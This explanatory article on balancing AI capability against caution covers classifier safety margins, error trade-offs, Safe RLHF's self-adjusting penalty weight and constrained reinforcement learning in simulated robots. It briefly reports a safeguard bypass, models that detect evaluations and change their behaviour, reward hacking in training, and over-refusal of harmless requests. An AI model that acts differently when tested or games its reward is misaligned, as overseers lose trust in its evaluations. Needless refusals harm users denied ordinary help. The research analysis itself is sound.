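# Should the balance between AI capability and caution be left to the optimizer?

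## What the balance is and what an optimizer could be asked to decide

The balance between AI capability and caution is the choice of how much usefulness to give up to lower the risk of harm. A developer can usually make a model more useful at some added risk, for example by letting it answer more kinds of question. In most cases people choose how far to go, by writing a rule or setting a threshold. Some training methods make part of the choice automatically, using an optimizer, the numerical procedure that adjusts a system to raise a score, to also adjust how heavily safety counts against performance. The optimizer is distinct from the AI system it produces, and whether an AI system should itself strike the balance is a separate question.

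Anthropic faced the choice in June 2026 when it released Claude Fable 5, a model capable enough in cybersecurity and biology for misuse to do serious damage. The company added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and send suspicious ones to a weaker model. According to the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic tuned these safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", and they triggered on average in less than 5% of sessions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked a band of requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this band the safety margin and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

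A wider band lets fewer dangerous requests through and turns away more people with ordinary ones. The software engineer Addy Osmani reported that a question about one's favorite lobe-finned fish went to the weaker model because it counted as biology. Other refusals do more harm. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, a post on the research blog of the security vendor Cisco Talos, argues that restrictive models hamper security teams during an attack, while the attackers use tools without such restraints. Within days of the launch, Anthropic was responding to user complaints that the safeguards were too broad, while the US government restricted the model because of a reported way to bypass them.

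### False approval and false rejection

A false approval accepts something harmful or useless, while a false rejection refuses or delays something safe and useful. An email spam filter makes both errors. Suppose it gives each message a suspicion score from 0 to 10 and blocks everything at or above a cut-off, and that of 1,000 messages, 900 are genuine and 100 are junk. With the cut-off at 7, it might let 20 junk messages through and block 5 genuine ones. With the cut-off at 5, it lets only 8 junk messages through but blocks 40 genuine ones. The filter is equally good at telling messages apart in both cases, but the stricter cut-off also blocks every message scoring between 5 and 7, which includes 12 junk messages and 35 genuine ones.

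Let *s* be the score and *t* the cut-off. The false approval rate is P(*s* < *t* | harmful), and the false rejection rate is P(*s* ≥ *t* | safe). Lowering *t* never raises the false approval rate and never reduces the false rejection rate. As long as the evidence behind the scores stays the same, changing *t* cannot improve both rates.

The usual names for these errors can be confusing because their meaning depends on what the test is meant to detect. A drug trial tests for a benefit, so a "false positive", or Type I error, is a false approval, and a Type II error is a false rejection. A safety classifier tests for danger, so Anthropic's "false positives" are harmless requests that its classifiers block, which are false rejections.

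Where the cut-off belongs depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If letting one dangerous request through does 99 times as much harm as refusing one harmless request, it is worth blocking any request with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. A developer who accepts that ratio will knowingly refuse many requests that are almost certainly harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes similar reasoning, explaining that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse there could be catastrophic. But the 99-to-1 ratio is a judgment about what matters, and it can't be derived from data about the requests themselves.

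### The trade-off curve

A harm measure is a number that stands for harm in training or review, such as a count of harmful answers. The trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, shows the best performance attainable at each level of the harm measure. If a system is below the curve, its developer could improve its safety or usefulness without reducing the other. On the curve, any further gain in performance brings more harm. The invented figures below describe two curves for a chatbot, one for an older safety method and one for a better one.

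| Harmful answers allowed per 1,000 | Best usefulness score, older method | Best usefulness score, better method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 92 |
| 3 | 88 | 96 |
| 4 | 91 | 98 |

Changing the threshold moves the developer up or down within one column. Moving to the column on the right requires a better safety method or better evidence about which requests are dangerous.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured a shift of the whole curve. They compared two generations of Anthropic's classifiers on requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. With both set to refuse 0.1% of the same collection of conversations, hired attackers found 0.0187 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts in the older system and 0.0089 in the newer one. These rates are based on only 13 and 2 weaknesses, respectively, so the size of the gain is uncertain.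 A later version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, where its predecessor had refused 0.38%, and was the hardest to break of the systems they tested.

Anthropic's August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier is harder to interpret. The company rewrote its rules for what counts as dangerous content, retrained the classifier, and cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful material, but it didn't report how often the old and new versions missed dangerous requests. A looser threshold would also have reduced the number of requests sent to the weaker model. The more detailed rules probably did improve the trade-off between catching dangerous requests and letting harmless ones through, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

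Evidence about the person asking can help as much as a better classifier. A criminal and a hired security tester may type the same request, but the tester has authorization for the work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model under two names. Fable has strict safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is for organizations that apply and pass verification. This lets verified organizations get more use out of the model without loosening the safeguards for everyone else.

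Comparisons between models can hide the trade-off between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports almost no correlation between the two rates (*r* = −0.032) across 21 language models. Refusals of harmless requests ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and several models had harmful compliance rates near zero. But these models come from different developers using different methods, so the comparison mixes many trade-off curves, and some models sit well below the best one. The result shows that improvement is possible, but not that a developer already on the best curve can make a model more cautious without also making it refuse more harmless requests. In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a test built on national security and public safety requests, no model kept both harmful compliance below 15% and refusals of harmless requests below 2%.

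*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found a clear trade-off between safety and helpfulness within a single experimental set-up, using language models that act through software tools. Across a range of training configurations, the models' scores fell along one downward line (*R*² = 0.77), and training for both at once only produced another point on that line. Yet the training data contained examples that scored high on both. An agent could, for instance, gather information with its tools and then offer the user clear options without acting. The optimizer did not arrive at these better strategies, which is a reason to doubt that adjusting the weight on safety will by itself produce a better trade-off.

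### The weight, the limit and the measure

"Leaving it to the optimizer" can refer to any of three decisions, and they differ greatly in how much they hand over.

The most modest is the penalty weight. People pick a harm measure *C* and a limit *d*, the highest value of *C* that they will allow, and the optimizer looks for the best performance *R* that respects the limit. A common technique is to maximize

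*R* − λ(*C* − *d*)

where λ, the penalty weight, is the amount of performance that the optimizer gives up to lower the harm measure by one unit. Automatic methods raise λ while harm exceeds the limit and lower it when there is room to spare. In the table's older method, moving from one harmful answer to two adds 20 points of usefulness, and moving from two to three adds 8. Any weight between 8 and 20 therefore holds the system at a limit of two. On a smooth curve that bends in this way, λ equals the slope at the limit. People who have fixed the measure and the limit have thereby fixed the weight too, whether or not they ever compute it, and the optimizer only has to find the number.

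Developers can instead fix the weight and accept whatever level of harm results. With a weight of 5, the older method does best at three harmful answers (88 − 15 = 73) and the better method at two (92 − 10 = 82). Some of the technical progress then reduces harm, whereas under a fixed limit of two harmful answers all of it would increase usefulness. But a fixed weight doesn't cap harm. If every usefulness score for the older method doubled, it would do best at four harmful answers with the same weight of 5, because each additional harmful answer would add twice as much usefulness as before.

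An optimizer free to set the limit *d*, with the sole aim of raising *R*, will pick the loosest value available. To get any other answer, somebody must decide how much weight to give harm, and whoever decides that has in effect chosen the limit. Such weights exist for drugs. A study described in the UCLA Anderson Review calculates a significance level, the accepted chance of approving a drug that does not work, of 4.6% for breast cancer drugs and 2.3% for hypertension drugs. For Fable 5, Anthropic's staff decided how wide to make the safety margin. Cunningham and colleagues fixed the rate of refusals rather than of harm, then measured how much harm got through.

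The harm measure determines what counts as harm. Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Dual-use work serves both attackers and defenders. Finding a software flaw counts as high-risk only if other widely available models could not easily find the same flaw. By that standard, the bypass that led to the government's restrictions was minor, because weaker models found the same flaws when Anthropic tested them. The same bypass would have looked serious under a measure that counted every flaw found.

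Any such number is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters, and a poor proxy causes errors even when people choose it in good faith. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* attributes excessive refusals to models responding to surface signals of risk rather than the user's intent. For example, Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, declined to build a website because its content would be debatable. An optimizer that can choose the measure as well as reduce it could pick one that is already low, which is easier than making the system safer. The weight and the limit would then offer no protection, because both would apply to the wrong number.

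### What drug approval can and cannot teach

Officials and developers already compare AI models with drugs. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, spoke of releasing models after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new medicine. The order that President Trump signed in June was much weaker, asking companies to submit their most powerful models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). *Certified Safe* (2024) had already recommended that governments seriously consider requiring approval for frontier models, the most capable models of their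 time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likens AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, and wants regulators to be able to block or reverse unsafe releases.

The comparison is useful mainly because the FDA has been making this choice for so long, and because researchers have tried to count its errors in both directions. *Drug Evaluations*, a paper on the two types of error, argues that American drug testing puts enormous stress on false approvals and largely ignores false rejections. A commentary from FEE, a free-market advocacy group, adds that regulators correct false approvals but almost never false rejections, because nothing further happens with a drug once they turn it down. People have long disputed how many deaths such delays have caused, but AI has no comparable record.

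The comparison with drug approval is weak on the size of the possible harm. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, points out that a drug's chemical properties are fixed and its risks bounded and measurable, while a language model's behavior emerges from billions of parameters over a nearly endless range of inputs. Lyons concludes that a government certificate would give a false sense of security, but harm that nobody can bound is equally a reason for more caution. Wrongly rejecting a model may also do more harm than wrongly rejecting a drug. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an advocacy essay, argues that models are general-purpose tools and that delaying one could slow progress across the whole economy. This argument is strongest against an all-or-nothing verdict and weaker against a partial restriction, such as Anthropic's release of Fable 5 with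 almost all of biology closed off. Anthropic estimated that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months.

A drug also works the same way in a trial as it does in a patient who buys it later. But AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release on an international scientific assessment, reports that some AI models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behavior accordingly. This makes the evidence less reliable, and a stricter pass mark may not fix that. A larger drug trial reduces random error, but a thousand more tests of a model that recognizes them can repeat the same misleading result.

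Finally, regulators can withdraw a drug, but whether anyone can withdraw an AI model depends on how its developer released it. Anthropic runs Fable 5 on computers that it or its partners control, so it was able to suspend access for every user on June 12, 2026 and restore it on July 1. But anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and keep them. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* warns that nobody can contain such a model after release and that others can retrain it to get past its safeguards. This reverses FEE's point about drugs, because a developer who wrongly holds back an open-weight model can still publish it later, but can't take it back after wrongly publishing it.

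## Safe RLHF: a language model trained with a self-adjusting safety penalty

Developers turn a language model into a chatbot partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same request, and a reward model learns from their choices to score answers as they would. An optimizer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. A rater who sees one helpful but dangerous answer and one safe refusal has to weigh helpfulness against safety. In ordinary RLHF, the balance between the two therefore comes from many small, unwritten judgments.

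In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) collected separate ratings of helpfulness and harm, so raters didn't have to weigh one against the other. Their method sets a limit on harm, and during training the weight on the harm penalty adjusts automatically to keep the model within that limit. Most later work on constrained training for chatbots builds on this paper.

### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

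The raters first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked answers to the same request twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. When the request is for advice on becoming a serial killer, an example from the paper, a detailed answer ranks higher on helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness, and the rater never has to decide which matters more.

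The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model *R*. It uses a standard formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*R*(A) − *R*(B)))

A lead of 2 points therefore means that raters prefer A about 88% of the time. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to every score would not change that percentage. This is fine for a reward, which the optimizer only has to raise, but a limit on harm needs a fixed zero point.

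The harm model, which the paper calls a cost model, is trained with an extra term that uses the raters' safety labels to push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Without that term, the scores matched the labels only 55.4% of the time. With it, they matched 95.62% of the time in the first round of training and about 85% in the two later rounds.

### How the penalty weight adjusts itself

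Dai and colleagues wanted the most helpful model whose every possible answer scores zero or less for harm. Reinforcement learning has no easy way to guarantee something about every answer, so they limited the average instead:

maximize average *R*, subject to average *C* ≤ *d*

Here *C* is the cost model's score, and the averages run over the training requests and the model's answers to them. (The paper uses *d* for an offset added to the average, which is the limit with its sign reversed.) The Lagrangian method subtracts a weighted penalty for harm, as before, and lets the weight move as well as the model:

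max over models, min over λ ≥ 0, of: average *R* − λ(average *C* − *d*)

Training adjusts the model to raise this expression and the penalty weight λ to lower it. If average harm is above the limit, raising λ lowers the expression without bound, so a model that exceeds the limit cannot be the solution. If average harm is below the limit, the expression is lowest when λ is zero, which removes the penalty. The solution is therefore the most helpful model that stays within the limit.

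In practice the training alternates between the two. The model answers a batch of requests, the reward and cost models score the answers, and the optimizer nudges the model towards a better combined score at the current weight. Then the weight moves. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the standard rule, which shifts the weight in the direction of the violation and never lets it fall below zero:

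new λ = max(0, λ + α(*C* − *d*))

The step size α sets how fast the weight reacts. Suppose α is 0.1, the limit is 25, and the weight starts at 1. If four successive measurements of average harm are 35, 30, 22 and 20, the weight moves as follows.

| Measured harm | Distance from the limit | Change in weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | +10 | +1.0 | 2.0 |
| 30 | +5 | +0.5 | 2.5 |
| 22 | −3 | −0.3 | 2.2 |
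| 20 | −5 | −0.5 | 1.7 |

After the last step the model is safer than the limit requires, and the weight is falling. If harm stays at 20, the weight will keep falling, and training will come to reward gains in helpfulness that also increase harm. The same happens whenever harm stays below the limit, so someone who wants a safer model has to lower the limit.

Dai and colleagues used a variant that adjusts the logarithm of the weight, in proportion to both the violation and the current weight. With a step size of 0.01 and harm 10 points over the limit, a weight of 1 rises to about 1.11, while a weight of 2 rises to about 2.44. The weight therefore changes more when it is already high, and it can approach zero but never reach it. The researchers also based the updates on a moving average of recent harm scores, which smooths out noise between batches.

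A second example shows how the limit affects the weight. Suppose the best performance attainable at harm level *c* is 10√*c*, so the slope of the trade-off curve is 5/√*c*. With a limit of 25, performance reaches 50 and the weight settles at 5/√25 = 1.0. With a limit of 4, performance reaches 20 and the weight settles at 5/√4 = 2.5. The first model is two and a half times as useful as the second and more than six times as harmful. Because the optimizer and the curve are the same in both cases, the whole difference comes from the limit that people chose. Researchers have studied in simulated robots whether the updates reliably settle near the right weight.

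A fixed weight can also work. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) keeps the weight constant and penalizes only average harm above the limit. On the curve above, with a limit of 25, each unit of harm beyond the limit adds at most one unit of performance. Any fixed weight greater than 1 therefore stops the model at exactly 25, so weights of 3 and 300 give the same result. More generally, the paper proves that if no reward is larger than *R*max, a weight of at least *R*max/ε keeps average harm within ε of the limit. The researchers used a moderate weight in their experiments and never calculated this bound, so the proof doesn't directly cover the models they trained.

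Capping the penalty weight too low is a problem, though. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, show that constrained training is equivalent to training against the worst penalty weight in a bounded range, provided that the range contains the right weight. In the example with a limit of 4, if a developer capped the weight at 2, the model would settle above the limit, at a harm level of 6.25.

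### What the experiment found

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small model that follows instructions and often gives harmful answers when asked for them. They trained it in three rounds, each time gathering new answers and ratings, training new reward and cost models, and fine-tuning the language model with the self-adjusting weight. The ratings cost about $70,000 and the training equipment about $120,000.

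Human raters judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, against 2.45% for the final model, which came from the third round. The test requests came from the 14 harm categories, public safety datasets and the researchers' own attacks, so these rates describe behavior under risky requests, not everyday use. Human raters also placed the final model 363.86 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 237.98 points above it for harmlessness on the Elo scale, which chess uses to rank players from their wins and losses. By the usual Elo formula, raters would prefer the final model's answer about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that the team used as a second judge, scored the gains at 244.91 points for helpfulness and 268.31 for harmlessness.

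All three rounds used the self-adjusting weight, but other parts of the training changed between rounds and could also have lowered harm. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers red-teamed their own model, searching for requests that still drew harmful answers. They added 464 such requests in the second round and 636 in the third, and they credit this data with making the models less harmful. They also collected new ratings and tightened the limit on the average harm score from 0 to −3. The paper doesn't separate these effects, so we can't tell how much the weight and each of the other changes contributed to the drop in harm from 53.08% to 2.45%.

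The comparison with fixed weights is a better test of the weight itself. The researchers trained models with seven fixed weights (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100). The two lowest and the three highest improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced models, but these still improved less than the model with the self-adjusting weight. This is decent evidence that adjustment saves a developer from searching by trial and error, but weaker evidence that no fixed weight would have done as well, because the researchers tried none between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5.

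In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) trained Alpaca-7B first for helpfulness and then for safety, with a weight they set by hand instead of one adjusted during training. They describe Safe RLHF as more complex and less stable than ordinary RLHF, and report that their own model was more helpful and more harmless than the one trained with Safe RLHF.

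Asking raters about helpfulness and safety separately seems to have helped by itself. When Dai and colleagues asked for a single overall preference on the first round's answers, raters agreed with one another 61.65% of the time. With separate questions, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Ordinary RLHF on the overall preferences made the model much more helpful but improved its harmlessness far less than Safe RLHF did. Two people choosing at random would agree on half of all paired choices, so agreement of 66 to 69% still leaves a lot of disagreement in the data that defines harm.

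### What people still decided

The optimizer in Safe RLHF adjusted one number, the penalty weight. People decided what the penalty applied to, including the 14 categories of risk. These include terrorism, child abuse and self-harm, but also "controversial topics, politics" and lying. A risk in any one category is enough to make an answer unsafe. If the team had left politics off the list, it would have trained a different cost model, and the same optimizer would have produced a chatbot more willing to discuss elections.

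People also chose the raters whose judgments trained the cost model. The researchers' contractor tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 whose answers matched the research team's at least 90% of the time. The team then checked a sample from every batch of ratings and accepted the batch only if agreement reached 90%. The cost model therefore reflects what these 70 people, trained to agree with one research group, considered harmful.

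Dai and colleagues also chose the limit themselves, setting it at 0 in the first round and at −3 in the next two. A limit of −3 is stricter than 0, but the scores have no natural unit, so a reader can't tell how many harmful answers it allows. A developer who sets such a limit has formally decided how much harm to accept, but only learns how much that is by training the model and counting the harmful answers.

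The researchers chose the requests too, changing the mix of ordinary, risky and red-team requests in each round. The average harm score depends on this mix. If cooking questions replaced half of the risky requests, average harm would fall and so would the weight, even though the model would answer each request as before. The researchers also chose the starting weight, the step size and when to stop training. The stopping point mattered because long training against the same reward and cost models leads to reward hacking, in which scores keep rising while the answers get no better. To avoid this, they compared versions of the model from different stages of training, partly by having people read a small set of answers, and kept one that was good enough.

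Errors in the harm measure carry over to the trained model. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model responds more to alarming words than to meaning. In one example, a novelist asked how a character might pick a lock, and the answer advised calling a locksmith or waiting. The cost model rated both this answer and a refusal containing the words "dangerous and unethical" as unsafe. An optimizer penalized by such a measure will learn to avoid alarming words.

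The rankings cause part of the problem. A rater comparing two harmless answers must still rank one as more harmful, which raises its score. Five answers to one request produce ten such comparisons but only five safe or unsafe labels, and Pandit and colleagues constructed an example of this size in which the comparisons push a safe answer's score above zero. Their replacement measure learns only from labels. The optimizer would enforce it as well as the original, but it builds in false rejections from the start because they chose to label any content with possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose.

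Dai and colleagues did not report how often their final model refused harmless requests, a fault people have since complained about in deployed chatbots. The helpfulness scores would reflect some of these refusals, but most of the test requests were chosen because they were risky.

### Why an average limit can hide rare severe harm

A limit on average harm allows safe answers to offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation" and give a minimal example in which a model answers two requests, with harm scores of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe.

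The effect is worse when the unsafe answers are rare and severe. Suppose a model gives 990 harmless answers scoring −5 each and 10 extremely dangerous ones scoring 20 each. Its average is −4.75, which meets even the stricter limit of −3 that Dai and colleagues used in their later rounds. If the harmless answers were even more cautious and scored −6, the average would fall further and leave room for more dangerous answers.

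The ratings behind the scores add to the difficulty. Raters ranked answers only against other answers to the same request, so they compared one insult with another, and one set of bomb-making instructions with another, but never an insult with the instructions. The data doesn't show how many insults would be as harmful as one set of bomb-making instructions, yet the average adds their scores together as if they were on the same scale.

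Peng and colleagues tested this problem on a model whose average harm was below the limit even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit made it no safer, because the limit was already satisfied. Their method, RePO, changes the penalty so that every answer with a harm score below zero counts as zero. Safe answers can then no longer offset unsafe ones, and the penalty disappears only when no answer is unsafe. The penalty's weight can rise to a fixed maximum but never fall, so training no longer gives up safety when harm drops.

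The table gives their results for models that began as Alpaca-7B. The stepwise method is the one from Wachi and colleagues.

| Training method | Average harm score | Safe answers, by the cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Stepwise | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |

Safe RLHF's model averaged far below the limit of zero, but almost one in ten of its answers was unsafe. RePO's average was only slightly lower, but it had fewer than half as many unsafe answers. By the reward model's scores, it was also more helpful than the original model, while Safe RLHF's was slightly less helpful. The last two columns use different test requests, so their levels aren't comparable, but the order within each column is informative. The cost model ranks Safe RLHF as safer than the stepwise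 method and GPT-4 ranks it as less safe, so which is safer depends on who or what measures the harm.

RePO penalizes all unsafe answers, but a developer may care most about the worst ones. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAD, a method that compares the whole spread of a model's harm scores with that of the model before safety training. RAD sorts each model's answers from least to most harmful, compares the two lists position by position, and requires a minimum total improvement. People choose how much each position counts. Equal weights give something close to a limit on average harm. Putting all the weight on the most harmful end limits the mean of the worst cases, a measure banks use for the risk of extreme losses.

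With this emphasis on the worst cases, 97% of a small model's answers were safe according to the cost model, against 93% for Safe RLHF. The small model's answers were more harmful on average than Safe RLHF's, but its worst answers were less harmful, so a limit on average harm would have favored Safe RLHF, the wrong choice for anyone worried about extreme harm. However, the reward model more often preferred Safe RLHF's answers. Two other versions did no better than Safe RLHF. Equal weights gave 92% safe answers, and limiting harm at a single position in the list gave 88%, with large differences between training runs. RAD's guarantee holds fully only if the new model is no worse than the old one at any position, but the training requirement counts improvements without subtracting increases in harm.

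Another language model judged pairs of answers to requests from HarmBench, an adversarial set not used in training. A version of RAD whose weights rise steeply towards the worst cases gave the less harmful answer in 28.0% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and the more harmful one in 19.9%, and the rest were ties. This suggests that giving more weight to the worst cases in training also reduces harm on unfamiliar requests, though the advantage is modest and comes from only three training runs.

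Developers also have to estimate harm from a sample of requests, so an unsafe model can pass by chance. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address this by holding back some of the requests during training. They train the model under a deliberately pessimistic version of the harm limit, then use the held-back requests to calculate an upper bound on its average harm. If the bound is above the limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The user chooses in advance the highest acceptable chance of returning a model that breaks the limit, which is in effect a maximum false approval rate.

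Suppose 1,000 held-back answers have an average harm score of −0.4 with a standard deviation of 8. The 95% upper confidence bound on the average is about +0.02, which is above the limit of zero, so the model fails. If 4,000 answers had the same average and spread, the bound would be about −0.19 and the model would pass. Testing more answers can therefore prevent a false rejection without loosening the standard. But the test still bounds only the average, so the model with 10 extremely dangerous answers in 1,000 would pass easily.

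None of these methods guarantees that every answer is safe. Pandit and colleagues considered a limit on each answer but rejected it because they expected training against the single worst answer to be brittle. RePO and RAD come closer to such a limit than Safe RLHF does, but both learn from sampled answers. A harmful answer that never appears in the sample, or that the cost model scores as safe, adds nothing to the penalty.

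### Setting the weight while the model generates text

All of these methods retrain the model, so a developer who wants a different limit has to train again. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, July 2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the penalty when the model answers. In the simplest version, the model writes several answers to a request, the reward and cost models score each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest *R* − λ*C*.

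A computer finds the weight by repeated halving, using a small set of sample requests. This works because, in the underlying theory, a higher weight never increases average harm. The computer tries the middle of a range, keeps the upper half if average harm is over the limit and the lower half if it is under, and repeats. After ten halvings, a range of 0 to 2 has shrunk to a width of about 0.002. The researchers call the result a "shadow price for harmfulness". As in Safe RLHF, people set the limit, which applies to average harm.

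For Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, the procedure set the weight at 0.6. Lower weights pushed average harm above the limit, and higher ones kept it below the limit but made the answers less helpful. Choosing among whole answers this way gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the methods that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF's retrained model did better. The researchers also tried steering the model word by word, but the same weight is only a rule of thumb there because the theory applies to complete answers.

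Results from their second judge, GPT-4o-mini, cast some doubt on how much the weight achieves. Its scores for the selected answers hardly changed whether the weight was 0, 0.6 or 2. The researchers conclude that it was judging overall quality, because its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness were strongly correlated (0.73, against 0.13 for the specialized reward and cost models). They may well be right, but the result could also mean that the weight improves scores from cost models more than it improves the answers.

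Because the adjustment takes little computation, a hospital and a games company can practically run the same model under different limits. The adjustment also makes the sample requests more important, because if users later ask for riskier things than the sample contained, average harm can exceed the limit while the weight stays the same. The researchers suggest repeating the estimate on reshuffled samples and using one of the higher resulting weights, but they have not analyzed how much protection this gives.

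## Tests of automatic penalty tuning in simulated robots

Dai and colleagues trained too few models to show how reliably a self-adjusting weight finds the right value, and their harm scores had no natural unit. Simulated robots allow a better test, because researchers can train hundreds of them with little computing power and the simulator counts every violation. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides a widely used set of tasks. In PointGoal, a simple robot drives across a flat floor to a series of targets and incurs harm when it enters a hazardous area. In the velocity tasks, legged robots run as fast as they can and incur harm when they break a speed limit. The return is the robot's total score in one attempt, and the harm measure is its total harm in that attempt.

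### Why the penalty weight overshoots

The standard rule for updating the penalty weight (the basic rule) sets the weight to a running total of how far harm has exceeded the limit, so the weight takes time to build up and run down. The robot's behavior also changes slowly, because each round of training only partly adapts it to the new weight.

An invented example shows the effect of these two delays. Suppose the limit on harm is 25, and harm stays constant when the weight is 2. Each round, harm falls by 10 for every unit of weight above 2 and rises by 10 for every unit below. Harm starts at 35, the weight starts at 2, and the basic rule has a step size of 0.1.

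| Round | Harm, basic rule | New weight, basic rule | Harm, proportional term added | New weight, proportional term added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 3 | 35 | 4 |
| 2 | 25 | 3 | 15 | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | 2 | 25 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 | 1 | 25 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 2 |
| 6 | 35 | 2 | 25 | 2 |
| 7 | 35 | 3 | 25 | 2 |

Under the basic rule, harm is back at the limit by the second round, but the weight is still 3, so harm keeps falling. After two rounds below the limit, the weight is down to 1, which is too low, so harm climbs back to 35 and the cycle repeats.

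Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw such cycles, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most tasks of an earlier robot suite. In one example the weight trailed harm by a quarter of a cycle, which engineers recognize as a symptom of a badly tuned integral controller, one that acts only on accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues replaced it with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard device in engineering:

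λ = max(0, *K*ₚ(*C* − *d*) + *K*ᵢ*I* + *K*ₔ max(0, *C* − *C*ₗₐₛₜ))

*I* is the running total of excess harm, *C*ₗₐₛₜ is the previous measurement, and each of the three constants *K* sets the strength of one term.

The proportional term depends only on the present excess, so it drops to zero as soon as harm returns to the limit. In the right-hand columns of the table, which include this term with a strength of 0.1, harm settles by the third round. Real training settles less neatly, but the term works in the same way. Under the basic rule, training follows the equation of an oscillating spring, and the proportional term adds friction.

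The derivative term depends on how much harm has risen since the last measurement. It can raise the weight when harm is climbing but still below the limit, which helps prevent overshoot. Stooke and colleagues designed the term to be zero when harm falls, so it never slows an improvement.

A larger step size also removed the cycles in their experiments, but the weight then swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the weight exactly solves the equations while the model's behavior is held fixed. The weight is then zero when average harm is below the limit and the highest permitted value when it is above. A usable rule therefore has to change the weight gradually, at a rate somebody has to choose.

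### Automatic rules against a fixed weight

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested how close the automatic rules come to the best attainable balance. For each of eight tasks, four in navigation and four in running, they trained robots at 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 and plotted the trade-off curve. They then chose two limits per task, read off the best fixed weight for each limit, and compared it with the basic rule and a PID rule. They repeated every configuration ten times, for a total of 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

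The table gives some of the results, averaged over the last 5% of training. Each entry is the return followed by the harm.

| Task | Limit | Best fixed weight | Basic rule | PID rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 10 | 5.80 at 8.49 | 6.62 at 9.06 | 22.34 at 27.47 |
| PointGoal | 25 | 23.80 at 25.48 | 22.83 at 25.52 | 24.73 at 30.84 |
| PointPush | 10 | 0.88 at 11.88 | 0.59 at 8.88 | 1.98 at 10.68 |
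| PointPush | 25 | 4.96 at 28.05 | 4.38 at 25.35 | 5.49 at 20.36 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2,862 at 4.82 | 2,746 at 22.26 | 2,965 at 16.76 |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 4,089 at 283.79 | 2,940 at 315.36 | 3,366 at 386.97 |

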